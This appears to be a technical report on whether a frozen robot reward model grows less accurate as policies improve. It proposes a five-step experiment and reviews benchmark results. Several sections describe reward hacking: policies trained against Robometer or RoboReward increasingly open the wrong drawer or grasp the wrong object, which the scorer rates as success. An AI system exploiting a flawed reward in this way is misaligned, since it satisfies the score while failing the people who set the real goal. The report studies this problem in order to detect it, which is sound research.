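# Testing successive robot policy generations against a frozen reward model

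## The question and the proposed experiment

A robot reward model is a learned program that scores how well a robot did a task, using a video of the attempt and the instruction the robot received. Its errors can follow a pattern. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm the task "open the middle drawer", and in some attempts it opened the upper drawer instead. They scored the videos with Robometer, a published reward model that here returned a probability of success. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.59, higher than the 0.34 average for attempts that opened the middle drawer. All other failures averaged 0.01.

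The sample was small (120 attempts, with 13 successes and 10 wrong-drawer openings), so the order of the top two averages could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for why wrong-drawer openings scored far above the typical attempt. The robot's control program had been trained on demonstrations, not on Robometer's score.

### Policies, rollouts and reward models

That control program is the *policy*. It turns the robot's camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. A *checkpoint* is a version of the policy that developers save during training. A *robot foundation model* is a policy trained on broad data to do many tasks. It is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which handles images, text and movements in one network. A *rollout* is one attempt by a policy at one task, recorded from start to finish.

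*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model built on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. For each video frame, the reward model estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is complete. Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER*, the documentation for a downloadable version, describes the usual setting, in which the model takes at most eight frames and returns one number. That number is either the progress estimate at the last frame or a binary value, which is 1 if the success probability passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The model receives no contact forces or object positions, so it must tell from images alone whether a peg is seated in its hole or only looks that way.

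*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout a single grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal. A 4 means the robot got the region and intent right but missed one minor requirement, and a 5 means it met every requirement. Such models are appealing mostly because they save labour. Lee and colleagues point out that without them, someone has to label each attempt by hand or write a scoring formula for each task, and those formulas are brittle.

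### What people do with the score

A score has roughly four uses: filtering training data, ranking policies, rewarding a policy during training and triggering a retry. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) list these uses in *FailBench* and note that developers typically treat the score as ground truth in all four. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same list in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 scoring methods for robots, and describe the consequences of an error in each case.

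In data filtering, a team records many rollouts, keeps those with high scores and trains the next policy to imitate them. A failure with a high score then enters the training set as a positive example, a problem that *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines in simulated robots. The problem also arose in practice in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), which used Robometer scores to pick segments of robot behaviour for fine-tuning. On a task with a marker, the scores sometimes failed to distinguish fine differences in placement, and the researchers set a cut-off to help keep poor segments out.

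Ranking policies demands less of a reward model, because the order can still be right if the model makes the same kinds of error at the same rates for every policy. If the error rates differ between policies, the ranking can be wrong and, in the survey's phrase, "the wrong checkpoint ships".

A score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to increase its expected reward. Liang and colleagues used Robometer this way to raise the success rate on one robot task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. The same training with RoboReward reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest scores to the wrong behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, and training then reinforced that behaviour.

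The last use is deciding, while the robot is running, whether to stop, carry on or try again. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* describes robots that detect the moment of completion to verify success, move to the next step or trigger a correction. In this use, false reports of success can do much more harm than missed successes. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deliberately corrupted a success detector's output at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, the robot system did no worse. At the higher rates, false reports of success hurt performance drastically, probably because the system moved on to the next command before finishing the current one. Missed successes did only moderate harm, but the test may understate that harm because each check failed independently. A later check could therefore usually correct the mistake, whereas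 a real detector may keep missing the same success.

### Why a rising score does not settle the matter

All four uses assume a reward model that worked on earlier policies will also work on later ones. The question is whether an unchanged reward model makes more errors about robot policies as they improve.

Weak policies fail in obvious ways, such as waving the arm about without touching anything, and the 0.01 average in the drawer trials suggests that such failures are easy to score. A stronger policy's remaining failures may look more like success, which would make them harder to score. But scoring could also become more accurate as policies improve. Robometer learns its progress estimates from expert demonstrations, which competent motion should resemble more than fumbling does. Liang and colleagues list exploration, compounding errors and noisy data collection as sources of rollouts unlike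 the training data, and a better policy should produce fewer compounding errors. Both effects could occur at once, making scores more accurate on successes and less accurate on failures.

The average score, which developers already have, can't answer the question. Suppose that ten of the 97 "other failures" in the drawer trials became proper successes, and each kind of attempt kept its average score. The overall average would rise by about 0.03. If the same ten became wrong-drawer openings instead, it would rise by about 0.05, so the worse policy would get the better score. Something close to this has happened in simulation. Luo and colleagues trained one starting policy on two different rewards, and Robometer's average rose by 0.061 with one and 0.056 with the other. Wrong-drawer failures increased only with the reward that produced the slightly larger rise.

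In this example, the reward model's weights stay the same, and so does the average score it gives each kind of attempt. Its error rate on failures still goes up, because more of the failures are now of the kind it scores badly. The error rate therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, so measuring it on one collection of videos doesn't establish what it will be for the next policy.

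### The experiment in outline

The proposed test has five steps.

1. Freeze one reward model: its weights, its prompt, the way it samples frames from a video and its threshold for success.
2. Put a series of policies in order by their measured success on the same tasks. Each step in the series is a *policy generation*.
3. Run every generation on the same robots, with the same cameras and starting positions.
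4. Have people or instruments decide whether each rollout succeeded, without using the reward model's score.
5. Compare the reward model's errors across the generations.

The third step matters because, as *EvoHIL* (2026) notes, changes in appearance can corrupt the output of a fixed visual success model. A new lamp in the laboratory could alone change the scores, and the change could be mistaken for an effect of better policies. The drawer trials are a good example for the fourth step because success there meant that the middle drawer had opened by at least 6 cm, which can be checked with a ruler.

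No published study appears to have combined all five steps. Wan and colleagues recommend a similar test, which measures a scorer's error on rollouts from the first and last checkpoints of a training run, labelled in the same way. The drawer study comes closest in practice. It uses a frozen reward model and measures outcomes separately from it, but on the physical robot it compares policies only before and after one round of training.

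### Counting the errors

Suppose an early generation makes 100 attempts, and the reward model labels each one a success or a failure. The counts are invented.

| | Robot succeeded | Robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model marks success | 36 | 6 |
| Reward model marks failure | 4 | 54 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of real successes that the reward model marks as successes, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of real failures that it marks as successes, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Each rate is divided by the total of its own column, so neither depends directly on how often the robot succeeds.

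Now suppose a later generation succeeds 80 times in 100, and the reward model passes 72 of the successes and again passes 6 failures. The true positive rate is still 90%, but because there are now only 20 failures, the false positive rate has tripled to 30%. This is clearly worse for someone who relies on the score to catch failures, but better for someone who uses it to pick training data, because failures now make up 6 of the 78 rollouts that pass (8%), down from 6 of 42 (14%). Since the same counts can show a reward model getting worse or better depending on the measure, the experimenters have to choose the measure before collecting data.

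The table also puts the trouble with rising scores in a compact form. If *s* is the true success rate, the share of rollouts that the reward model passes is

share passed = (true positive rate × *s*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *s*)).

For the later generation, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 78%. A policy still at 40% success would produce the same 78% if the false positive rate had risen to 70%. Distinguishing these two cases requires an independent count of successes.

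Both rates depend on the threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every success outscores every failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.1, the success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if every score drifted upwards by the same amount, even as more failures crossed a fixed threshold.

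### Unfamiliar behaviour and behaviour trained against the scorer

Suppose that the errors do grow. There are two quite different reasons why they might, and they call for different remedies.

One possibility is that the new policies behave in ways the reward model's training data did not cover. *GIFT* (2026) describes how learned robot rewards in general become unreliable on novel inputs. A policy might approach a cup from a new angle, or recover from a slip with a movement that the training videos do not show. This can happen even if the policy's developers have never heard of the reward model. The resulting errors can make scores too high or too low, and there is no particular reason for them to favour the robot.

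The other is that training has pushed the policy towards the reward model's mistakes. If wrong-drawer openings score 0.59 while most failures score 0.01, reinforcement learning on that score will make wrong-drawer openings more common, even if no one intends it. These errors do favour the robot, because training selects for high scores. This is called *overoptimisation*, which means that the score keeps rising without a matching gain in the real goal. *CoRe* (2026) describes the same problem in a video generator fine-tuned against a fixed reward model, where the reward can keep rising as video quality falls.

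Wan and colleagues' main distinction is the same. They argue that errors tend to average out over many rollouts when a policy had no access to the score, but that when training searches for high scores, a single rare type of rollout that the model scores wrongly may be enough to make the score unusable. The averaging argument seems too optimistic here. It holds for scattered errors, but the wrong-drawer scores were all biased in the same direction, even though the policy had never been trained on Robometer. Training on the score also pushes the policy to produce such rollouts more often.

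An experiment that mixed the two kinds of policy could reveal a growing error rate but not its cause. If the cause is unfamiliar behaviour, the natural remedy is to retrain the reward model on recent rollouts, and a team that uses scores only to rank other people's policies has as much reason to worry as anyone else. If the cause is training against the score, that team may be fairly safe, and the remedy is to change how developers train their policies.

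Keeping the two apart takes care, because a score can influence a policy without serving as its reward. A policy that imitates rollouts chosen by Robometer, as in the marker example, has already been partly selected for Robometer's mistakes. One of the starting policies in the drawer study had similar exposure, because its earlier training included a stage of reinforcement learning against RoboReward and another that weighted examples by their Robometer scores. Switching to a different reward model for the test may not remove the problem. Robometer and RoboReward both build on vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL family and could well share some blind spots, so a policy trained against one is a doubtful choice for a clean test of the other.

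## Evidence from reward models scoring fixed sets of robot videos

Most published evidence on the accuracy of robot reward models comes from tests on fixed sets of rollout videos. Researchers obtain a trusted label for each video, usually from a person, and measure how closely the reward model's scores agree with the labels. Anyone can later score the same videos with a newer reward model and compare the results. The proposed experiment would instead keep the reward model fixed and change the policies in the videos.

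### Grading attempts from 1 to 5

RoboRewardBench, the test set Lee and colleagues released with RoboReward, contains 2,831 videos, each graded from 1 to 5. Of the grades not described earlier, a 2 means a small change towards the goal, and a 3 means good progress that still misses a major requirement or several requirements.

The researchers had too few videos of failures because most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and demonstrations normally show the task done properly. They therefore made failures from successful videos in two ways. The first was to pair a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The second was to keep the original instruction but cut the video off before the robot finished.

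The other 1,000 test videos came from RoboArena, where people compare policies on physical robots and score each attempt. They are the only test videos that show policies controlling robots, and none of their failures were created artificially.

One person checked the label on each video. The checker could see the proposed grade and an argument for it by GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. Seeing these probably made the checker more likely to agree. The researchers also threw out every video whose label the checker rejected. That gives cleaner labels but may remove many of the hard cases, which are likely to include a strong policy's near misses.

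Lee and colleagues tested 22 models and reported the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a model's grade and the label. RoboReward 8B, the larger of their two reward models, had the lowest error at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, and the smaller RoboReward 4B had 0.845.

Results varied widely across the 23 subsets of videos. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. On one set of household tasks its error was 1.200, while GPT-5's was 0.283, even though GPT-5 did worse overall. Some of this variation is noise, since the smallest subset has 19 videos. But the household set has 60, and such a wide gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

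The overall figure gives every subset equal weight, so it depends very little on policy rollouts. RoboArena supplies 35% of the videos but only about 4% of the score. On RoboArena alone, RoboReward 8B's error was 0.768, compared with 0.847 for Qwen3-VL 8B, the general model that Lee and colleagues started from. Training therefore reduced the error by 0.079 on RoboArena, compared with 0.234 on the subsets built from demonstrations.

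Another of their comparisons supports this. Training RoboReward 4B without the manufactured failures raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changed its error on RoboArena, which went from 0.806 to 0.797. The rise in overall error is partly unsurprising, because without those failures every Open X-Embodiment video in the training data had the top grade. But training on manufactured failures did not make RoboReward any more accurate on the real policy rollouts in RoboArena, so a good score on manufactured failures is weak evidence of how accurately a reward model will grade the next policy.

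### Ranking attempts at the same task

Robometer handles the shortage of labelled failures differently. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues assume that progress in an expert demonstration rises steadily from the first frame to the last, and they train the model to predict that progress and to mark success only at the end. A failed attempt has no such obvious progress label, so the researchers added a third output, a *preference* for whichever of two videos better completes the instruction.

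Each training pair matches a better attempt at a task with a worse one, a video of the requested task with a video of a different task, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length to choose between them. The full training collection, RBM-1M, has more than one million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including simulated and failed attempts.

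To test the result, the developers recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions, in scenes outside the training data of every model they compared. They then checked whether each model's final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. They measured this with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means the two shares are equal.

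Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. Without ties, these scores would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly and RoboReward about 74%. But RoboReward has only five grades, so it probably produces many ties. Tied pairs add nothing to the score in the standard form of the measure, so part of the gap may come from RoboReward's coarse scale rather than less accurate ranking.

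Training on failures clearly improved Robometer's score. A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding preferences raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Retraining a reward model as new failures appear may therefore help, but a frozen model can't learn from failures that no policy had produced when it was trained.

Many papers also report how well a model's progress estimates follow time in successful videos. Robometer's correlation on the new scenes was 0.94, against 0.88 for RoboReward 8B. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also used a frame's position in the video as the correct answer, and its training cut the average progress error from 0.378 to 0.302. These tests need no labeling, but a score that simply rises with time would do well on them, and they don't measure false positives on failed attempts.

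*TOPReward* (2026) turns a general vision-language model into a reward model without further training. The score is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked whether the robot completed the instruction. The paper also introduced ManiRewardBench, a test set of 653 episodes covering 130 tasks on four robot platforms, with human judgements as the reference. On measures of progress, TOPReward is competitive with reward models trained on large robot datasets. But when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran it on their new scenes, its Kendall's tau was only 0.13.

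These results need not conflict. To evaluate progress, TOPReward rescales each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This keeps the shape of the curve but removes any difference in level between a failed attempt and a successful one. A good result on progress therefore can't show whether the model separates failures from successes, which is what matters for the frozen-reward experiment.

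### Newer reward models and natural failures

Reward models have improved quickly. *FLORA* (2026) presents a new one, Flora-Rewarder, and gives recent results on both test sets. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are general-purpose models.

| Model | Mean absolute error on RoboRewardBench (lower is better) | Kendall's tau on Robometer's new scenes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | 0.720 |
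| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.823 |
| RoboReward | 0.665 | 0.470 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.635 |
| Robometer | 0.750 | 0.655 |

The figures for RoboReward and Robometer come from earlier papers that used their own procedures, so small differences between rows may mean little. The larger differences show that the best model depends on the test. RoboReward beats Robometer at grading but clearly loses at ranking, and the order of Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6 Astra also reverses between the two tests. A reward model frozen at the start of 2026 would now be well behind the best available, but its errors on newer policies could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

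*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026) reports the fixed-set test closest to this report's question. Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, with only naturally occurring failures. They used the videos to test 27 reward models and general-purpose models. Part of the testing covered attempts that went through the right motions without the required effect, or that broke a condition in the instruction, such as which object to use or where to put it. They counted how often such a failure scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task.

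Few failures did for Robometer, Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol, but at least half did for TOPReward and two versions of another reward model, VLAC. Robometer's result is better than the drawer trials suggested. Two drawers in one cabinet may be harder to tell apart than most pairs of objects, or Robometer may be weak only on certain tasks.

Reward models were much worse at catching wrong placements from moment to moment than at catching dropped objects. When a robot put an object in the wrong place, the score should have fallen, but even specialised reward models lowered it in at most half of such cases, and general-purpose models did worse. Liang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. If stronger policies drop fewer things but still sometimes choose the wrong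 destination, a larger share of their failures will be wrong placements, which are harder to score, as in the drawer example.

Such failures are rare in ordinary recordings, so the researchers had to collect them deliberately. A test set sampled at random from today's policies would contain too few of them to reveal the problem.

### The same videos, different scores

A reward model can also score the same video differently when the instruction is reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, reworded the instructions for 2,390 RoboRewardBench trajectories in 21,673 ways without changing the meaning. Some versions used synonyms, some changed the sentence structure, and some described the desired end state instead of the action (or the reverse). Three language models checked each version, and the researchers discarded it if any model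 found a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 versions that human annotators had flagged.

They then counted the trajectories that received a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another. With synonyms, this happened on 3.4% of trajectories for RoboReward 8B. Switching the wording between action and end state raised the figure to 11.4%. General-purpose models were usually less consistent. With the second kind of rewording, the figure was 30.0% for GPT-5.1 and 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. In the frozen-reward experiment, every policy generation should receive identically worded instructions.

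Factors other than wording probably also affect the scores. *Robo2Process* (2026) retested both RoboReward models on the RoboArena part of RoboRewardBench. Before further training, the errors were 1.089 for RoboReward 4B and 0.996 for RoboReward 8B, compared with 0.806 and 0.768 in the original paper. Different prompts or choices of frames could produce such gaps. A shift of 0.2 to 0.3 in one model's error between two evaluations could easily hide a real change between policies or create a false one. Comparing published scores from different papers therefore cannot replace scoring every policy with one unchanged set-up.

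### What an agreement rate leaves out

In their survey of scoring methods, Wan and colleagues pointed out that a single agreement rate for this kind of test omits the nature of the errors, the confidence interval and the kind of rollout.

When a reward model and a human label disagree, either may be wrong, and few papers report how often the human labels are. The survey also asks researchers to report false positives and false negatives separately, because mean absolute error combines them. Lee and colleagues describe a robotics model from Google that gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and a 2 to an attempt that opened it. The false positive is off by 4 grades and the false negative by 3, so they add similar amounts to the average error despite their different consequences.

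An average can also hide rare but severe mistakes. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the instruction was to put an onion in a pot, but the robot left the onion on the table and placed an egg on the pot. The correct grade was 1. RoboReward 4B gave it a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave it a 5. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the advantage of their own reward model, so it does not show how common such errors are. It does show that they can still occur after training on changed instructions, which should teach a model to reject the wrong object.

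The second omission, the confidence interval, matters because test sets range from about a hundred clips to a few thousand trajectories. If a model agrees with people on 90 of 100 clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. With 2,831 clips, the range would narrow to about 89% to 91%, but it widens again when the videos are split by policy. Suppose the 1,000 RoboArena test rollouts came equally from ten policies that each failed half the time. Each policy would then have 50 failures, and a measured false positive rate of 10% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 21%.

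The third omission is the kind of rollout. Wan and colleagues cite a case in which one scoring model's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded robot videos and videos of the same tasks generated by another model. They then audited 13 widely used resources to check whether each scorer's errors had been measured on the kind of data it would be applied to. RoboReward, Robometer's training collection and ManiRewardBench all passed.

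That verdict is too favorable when a frozen reward model has to score successive policy generations, because real robot video is a broad category and a stronger policy can produce a new kind of rollout within it.

### Older policies in the training data

None of these papers appears to report a reward model's error separately for each policy, let alone in order of policy strength. Lee and colleagues break their results down by source dataset, and Liang, Lin and colleagues by type of failure. Some of the data for an analysis by policy already exist. RoboArena is designed to compare policies, so its organisers should know which policy made each rollout. Regrouping the 1,000 test videos by policy would take very little work compared with running new robot trials.

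The results would be hard to interpret, though, because the reward models were trained on rollouts from the same collection. RoboReward's training data include 7,337 RoboArena rollouts, about 16% of the total. Lee and colleagues ensured that no task description appeared in both the training and test data, but they did not separate the policies in this way. RoboReward could therefore have learned how a particular policy moves and fails, and then been tested on the same policy. Robometer was also trained on RoboArena rollouts and their human progress scores. Its new test scenes avoid that overlap, but they vary the robot and the setting, not the strength of the policy.

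RoboArena dates from 2025, so both reward models may have had more exposure in training to its policies than to newer ones. If RoboReward made more errors on a late 2026 policy than on one from RoboArena, the cause could be the newer policy's greater skill or RoboReward's lack of exposure to it. The size of the exposure effect is unknown. All of RoboReward 8B's training lowered its error on RoboArena by only 0.079, which suggests that exposure to particular policies adds little to its average accuracy. But an average could hide a larger effect on false positives, and Lee and colleagues did not report a version trained without RoboArena. Testing a new policy that is no stronger than the old ones would help separate the two explanations, because extra errors on its rollouts could not come from greater skill.

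## Evidence from training policies against a frozen reward model

Wan and colleagues found that researchers validate robot scorers in three ways: checking agreement with human labels, training a policy on the score and measuring how well the policy performs, or searching for cases where the score is wrong. Fixed sets of videos measure only agreement. A training experiment resembles the proposed test in that the policy changes while the reward model stays the same, but in training the policy changes because of the score.

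### The precedent in language models

The best-known measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They labelled pairs of answers with this *gold* reward model, trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the labels, and then optimised a language model against one fixed proxy at a time. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

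One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For that method the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at *d* = α/β.

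Gao and colleagues also briefly tested whether a stronger policy exploits a fixed proxy more, by comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to keep a reward model frozen, but it covers only two sizes of language model. Luo and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that suggests the opposite, that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more effectively.

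How far a policy can usefully go also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the real gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(*K*, log *M*),

where *K* is the KL divergence that training allows and *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Freezing a reward model fixes *M*. Once *K* passes about log *M*, further optimisation has nothing real left to gain and may do harm. More data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. This limit applies to policies that improve by pursuing the score. A robot policy that improves because its developers collected better demonstrations can move a long way from its predecessor without any pressure from the reward model.

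### The case that offline accuracy is enough

Lee and colleagues provide the main evidence that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts reliably predicts how well it will train a policy. Such a link would give developers much less reason to run harder tests. Using three simulated robot tasks from Robomimic, they measured the error of several checkpoints of a reward model, and of the general model it started from, on held-out attempts. They then trained policies with each model until performance levelled off. Accuracy and final policy performance had a correlation of 0.83.

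That is a strong relationship, but it leaves about 31% of the variation in performance unexplained. The reward models also ranged from untrained to fully trained, so the result mostly shows that policies trained with bad reward models perform badly. Developers normally choose among reward models that are all fairly good, and the correlation could be much weaker within that narrower range.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a physical WidowX arm, using three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

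| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, had a higher error than RoboReward on the fixed test set and also trained worse policies here, so the offline ranking matched the policy results. It is much less clear how close RoboReward came to the human rewards, because with 20 trials each, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as 50% against 75% about one time in five.

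Liang and colleagues found a similar link in simulation. They trained policies with three versions of their reward model, Robometer, on two tasks that were not in any version's training data. The version that best ranked successes above failures also trained a good policy in the fewest attempts. They chose tasks on which a policy trained with a plain success signal eventually succeeds nearly 100% of the time, so the comparison measures how fast a policy learns and can't show whether a reward model eventually teaches the wrong behaviour.

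One reason to expect such cases is that a reward model with low prediction error can still produce a policy with high *regret*, meaning that the policy falls far short of the best one available. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri and colleagues (2025), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, for this point. Suppose a reward model's only mistake is to give full marks to a trick that appears in 1 of 1,000 recorded attempts. Its average error is tiny, but a policy trained hard enough on its score may still end up doing the trick almost every time.

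Liang and colleagues report a milder case on a physical robot. The smaller RoboReward model often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, as described earlier. Because the same score also determined when an attempt was finished, these false positives both rewarded the mistake and ended attempts early. The effect was worse on a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, where the reward model's output also determined when the robot moved on to the lid. Training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. Robometer's developers ran this comparison, but the mechanism is plausible, and the drawer study later found it in Robometer too.

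### Training on the drawer task

Luo and colleagues built two tasks in a physics simulator. In one, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm when the upper drawer starts partly open. In the other, it must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. A *wrong-object failure* is an attempt in which the arm fails the requested task but performs the requested action on the other drawer or cube. For the drawer task, this means pulling the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator's record of positions and contacts, which the reward models never receive, determines the outcome.

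The policies were *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise, over several steps, into a short sequence of movements. Each had learned one task from demonstrations. Luo and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning. The reward was frozen Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt. One training run took 40 rounds of 126 attempts. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in the same way on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They did five runs with each reward and tested all the resulting policies on the same 512 random seeds.

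Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer, a wrong-object failure, in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points. The measured rise in wrong-object failures was 1.6 points, with a margin of error of 3.6, so they may not have risen.

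The repeated runs make an unlucky seed an unlikely explanation. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs, while the change in the five completion runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. If the choice of reward made no difference, the probability of seeing no overlap between the two groups would be 0.008. Three more runs with each reward gave the same separation.

The same problem appeared with another reward model and with another way of using Robometer. Three training runs against RoboReward 8B raised the success rate by 5.9 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 11.6. Three more runs used Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards progress at each step and treats the task as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. They raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1. In a separate batch of drawer attempts, that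 0.6 threshold counted 89% of wrong-drawer openings as successes, but only 73% of real successes.

Luo and colleagues then moved the policies to a physical Franka arm, with a cabinet of the same dimensions and no further training. In each of 120 rounds, the arm made one attempt with the starting policy, one with a Robometer-trained policy and one with a completion-trained policy, in random order. A change in lighting during the study would therefore have affected all three about equally. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of attempts with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training. The difference between the two kinds of training has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points. The evidence that success rose on the robot is weaker, because the increase from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training could be chance.

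The last column of this table, calculated from their results, shows what share of each policy's failures were on the wrong drawer.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 17% |
| Simulation: trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 34% |
| Simulation: trained on completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 23% |
| Robot: starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% | 9% |
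| Robot: trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% | 29% |
| Robot: trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 13% |

The completion rows are the most relevant to a frozen reward model that scores other people's policies, because completion training never used Robometer's score. In simulation, wrong-drawer openings still rose from 17% to 23% of failures, mainly because the policy made fewer failures of other kinds. Robometer scores wrong-drawer openings well above those other failures, so its false positive rate probably would have risen too. The effect is modest, and the robot trials contain too few failures to confirm it, but it suggests that a policy can become harder to score without being trained against the scorer.

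### Why both outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for an idealised kind of reinforcement learning, which seeks a high reward but charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. Suppose that the starting policy produces rollout *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, that the rollout earns reward *r*ᵢ, and that the trained policy produces it with probability *p*ᵢ. Training then maximises

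Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − β Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets the price of moving. A large β means gentle optimisation. (This β is unrelated to the constant in Gao and colleagues' curve.)

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total. The quantity *r*ᵢ − β log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) must therefore be the same for every rollout. Rearranging gives

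*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

*Z* is also the average of exp(*r*/β) over the starting policy's rollouts, so a rollout becomes more common exactly when its weight, exp(*r*ᵢ/β), is above that average. Under gentle optimisation, exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β, so the condition becomes an above-average reward. In that case, a class of rollouts also becomes more common when its average reward is above the overall average.

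The calculation below illustrates this with the drawer figures. It uses an illustrative β of 0.5 and gives every attempt the average Robometer score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

The average weight is 2.08, so successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while all other outcomes become rarer. Robometer correctly scores successes above wrong-object failures here, but only slightly. Wrong-drawer openings still increase because they only have to outscore the attempts they replace, most of which are fumbles.

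Luo and colleagues did the calculation more carefully, using each attempt's own score and choosing β to match the rise in reward from training. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Across all eight Robometer runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Some mismatch is expected because the formula only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas real training also changes the movements themselves.

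They could also follow individual seeds in a second study, which began with the *warm start*, their name for the policy that had earlier exposure to both reward models. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes and 189 to wrong-object failures. Changes between successes and wrong-object failures nearly cancelled out, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. These results match what the formula predicts.

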